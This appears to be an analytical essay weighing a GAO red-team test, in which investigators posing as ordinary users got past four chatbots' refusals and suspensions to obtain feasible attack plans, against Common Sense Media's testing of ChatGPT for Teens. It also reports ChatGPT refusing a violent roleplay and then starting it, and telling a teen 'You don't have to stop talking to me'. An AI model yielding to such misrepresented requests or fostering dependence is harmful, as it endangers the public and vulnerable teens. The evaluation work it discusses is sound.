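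Brinsa (2026), a consultancy founder who writes about chatbot failures, describes the method in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, using each answer to decide what to write next. They started on free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. They planned to end a test when the chatbot gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

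Testing with only the prewritten prompts would have produced a failure rate of zero for the same four products. The improvised attacks were apparently not very sophisticated, since GAO says it used "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". But the people behind the personas were professional investigators, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

In every case the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around them. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It found some mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place, and could not verify every step.

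The investigators ran only one test on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). One success in one try is weak evidence about any one chatbot, because by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with any success rate above 2.5%. The four results together are more informative. If each test had an even chance of success, all four would have succeeded only about 6% of the time, so these investigators could probably have succeeded in more than half of repeated tests. The results can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO didn't publish which chatbot produced which plan and no chatbot faced both scenarios.

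### Three bad answers out of 325

Brinsa reports that OpenAI wrote to GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9%. GAO tested ChatGPT once and got an attack plan, but one test is too few to estimate a failure rate.

The results differ partly because OpenAI graded single responses, while GAO looked at what the investigators had at the end. An attacker may need only three bad answers and can ignore the 322 good ones. The two sides also defined success differently. OpenAI asked whether a response broke its policy, and GAO asked whether somebody could probably carry out the plan. Since GAO says the information wasn't new, the investigators may have assembled much of the plan from answers that the policy allows. If so, even perfect enforcement of the policy might not stop someone from assembling such a plan.

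The 0.9% isn't a prevalence figure either, because the responses OpenAI reviewed presumably all went to investigators who were trying to plan an attack.

### The companies' comments

None of the companies denied that testers could get harmful content from their chatbots. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can do this by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it could not verify it. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond, and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each new model.

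Anthropic's remark about verification is fair as far as the public is concerned, because GAO redacted the specific results and model details. But ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked.

Google's point applies to all four companies. They told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, and Brinsa writes that people no longer use the versions GAO tested. The argument that the version that failed is not the one on sale is weaker here than it was for Meta, because the public had access to these versions and anyone could have tried in April what the investigators did. None of the comments Mascaro quotes mentions retesting the current products with investigators who are free to improvise.

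### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on when it knows or suspects that a user is between 13 and 17. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, happened to have tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and it ran the same prompts again after the launch. The organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute did the work, and the results appeared in October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

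The institute's testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. They entered a teenager's age when they created most of the accounts, linked some of them to a parent's account, and generally left the settings alone. For mental health they used 390 prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. The testers then recorded what ChatGPT recommended to a 13-year-old's account:

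| Share of responses to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe. One reason was that ChatGPT gave a resource less than 95% of the time on the subjects of suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

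Unlike the failures GAO found, these were omissions. ChatGPT generally did not explain methods of self-harm or draw up starvation diets, and the institute's clinicians judged much of what it wrote to be sound. The institute set the 95% threshold itself, so a miss isn't necessarily a violation of OpenAI's content policy.

The institute's summary, "more than one in four", makes the misses sound more alarming than they are. After the launch, 26% of the responses gave no crisis resource, but only 6% failed to encourage the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. So at least 20% of the responses left out a crisis resource but did encourage the teenager to talk to an adult. That may be good advice for teenagers who get on with their families. It is much less use to a teenager who can't talk to family, and a missing hotline number could then matter a great deal.

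The table is better evidence of how the product behaved in September than of the launch's effect. A fall from 77% to 74% on 201 prompts could easily be chance. The drop in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, especially on depression, where they fell from 63% of responses to 3%. But the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen features may not be the cause. The institute also didn't measure how well its graders agreed.

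More referrals aren't always better. None of the 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. The institute worries that a teenager who keeps seeing unnecessary referrals will stop reading them. Training ChatGPT only to pass the 95% threshold might make unnecessary referrals more common, much as training against forbidden content can produce needless refusals.

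Other protections worked better. ChatGPT refused all requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch, although it would play a tester's partner if the tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" It refused violent roleplay less reliably. It told one tester that it wouldn't play out a scene in which someone threatens herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. This violated OpenAI's own rules for under-18s, which forbid first-person violent roleplay even when it isn't graphic.

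The institute also tested whether a teenager who had lied about their age would get these protections. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about topics such as middle school and locker combinations. ChatGPT sometimes correctly gave the user's age as 13 in its replies, but it never switched an account to the teen version. OpenAI's age prediction relies partly on an account's age and its use over time, so it might do better with a child who has used the same account for a year, though it is hard to see why a stated age of 13 wasn't enough.

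### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI said that Common Sense Media's testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch. The objection is clearest for the alerts that OpenAI can send to parents who have linked their accounts with their teenager's, which cover signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder.

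The institute's testers created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, and played four teenagers in crisis to find out what triggers an alert. One of the four, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, asked for help to end her life. No alert arrived, although the conversations were explicit from the first few exchanges and lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

While reviewing a draft, OpenAI told the Youth AI Safety Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

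OpenAI's objection is a good one for the accounts linked for under three hours, because tests on them can't show whether a working alert system would have noticed the conversations. The other accounts still count as evidence, but the institute doesn't say how many there were. That number matters a lot, because a system that caught half of such conversations would miss two in a row 25% of the time, but six in a row less than 2% of the time.

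The institute's main conclusion was that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, because all four alerts in its longer tests came on accounts that testers had used for weeks. But those accounts had presumably also been linked for much longer, so the three-hour wait may be another explanation. The wait can't explain everything, since one alert before the launch came three days after the first crisis message.

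The objection also reflects poorly on OpenAI because the company updated its help page to mention the wait only after the institute's review. Before then, a parent who linked the accounts because of a frightening evening would have had no reason to think the alerts weren't working yet. During those first hours, a family would experience what the institute found.

### When one success is enough

GAO's tests show that a determined person could obtain an attack plan. They don't show that an ordinary user would come across one. The developers' point about ordinary users is true but nearly irrelevant to mass violence, because the risk comes from people who seek out such plans.

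Suppose that a chatbot gives 100 billion answers a year, and that 20 users who want to plan a mass killing each get a complete plan over 300 answers. Even if all 6,000 answers count as violations, the prevalence is one in about 17 million. It would also be practically zero if the chatbot had refused all 20 people, so the figure can't be used to tell a safe chatbot from a very dangerous one. Forecasts from real conversations wouldn't help either, because they can't measure anything so rare.

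An average also gives the chance of success for someone who picks a chatbot at random and tries once, but an attacker can keep trying and choose the weakest product. If four chatbots each had an independent 10% chance of complying, an attacker who tried all four would have a 34% chance of succeeding with at least one.

ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings. It also mentions users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with an AI company's model.

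However, rejecting a chatbot because any one tester succeeded would be too strict. Anthropic is probably right that a sufficiently determined tester can get something harmful out of any system, so no chatbot could pass. It matters how much work the attack takes and how much the attacker gains from it. In GAO's test, the work took less than 12 hours, and the gain was mostly time, since the chatbots put together in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The best way to measure that gain would have been to have other investigators make the same plans with a search engine, but GAO did not do this.

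The chance of getting caught also matters. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after the tests, too late to keep them from getting an attack plan. But carrying out an attack takes longer than planning one, so a company that notices a conversation the next day can still call the police. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). A test that ends when the chatbot answers can't measure how well this later detection and reporting works.

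### When frequency matters

Homework is at the other extreme. The institute's testers attached an assignment and asked ChatGPT to complete it. In 80 runs, ChatGPT for Teens suggested its tutoring feature 91% of the time but completed the assignment every time. The testers used no tricks, and many teenagers presumably make the same request, so the result is probably close to what happens in ordinary use. A student who skips one essay isn't seriously harmed, so parents and schools would want to know how many students do this, how often, and whether they learn less as a result.

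The same is true of a chatbot that talks like a friend. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The institute is right to object to that reply, but any harm would come from months of such conversations, and a transcript can't show how many teenagers have them.

The institute says it rates each harm by severity and likelihood. This is sensible, but its evidence of likelihood comes from its own test runs. It calls shortcuts on homework "highly likely" because they worked in most or all of those runs. That is the chance that ChatGPT complies when a teenager asks, but how often the harm occurs also depends on how often teenagers ask.

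Judging the risk from conversations about suicide and self-harm requires evidence of both how often the chatbot fails people in crisis and how many such people there are. One harmful or missing answer can matter a great deal, as with an attack plan, but the person at risk may write only once. The institute's test provides an estimate of the failure rate. On prompts about suicide and self-harm that called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT for Teens failed to give one 12% of the time.

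OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied to a million teenagers, 1,500 of them would show such signs in a given week. If each sent one message that called for a crisis resource, and chatbots failed as often as they did on the psychiatrists' prompts, about 180 would not get one. The real number could be much higher or lower, because teenagers may differ from adults, people in crisis usually send more than one message, and the psychiatrists' prompts may be easier or harder than real messages.

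OpenAI could replace this guesswork with data from software it already runs to look for signs of crisis in teenagers' conversations. It could publish the share of flagged conversations in which ChatGPT recommended a hotline or a professional. That figure would leave out conversations the software failed to recognise, so outside testers would still have to look for those. But it would come from teenagers who use the product, so OpenAI could not object that someone had written the prompts to make ChatGPT fail.
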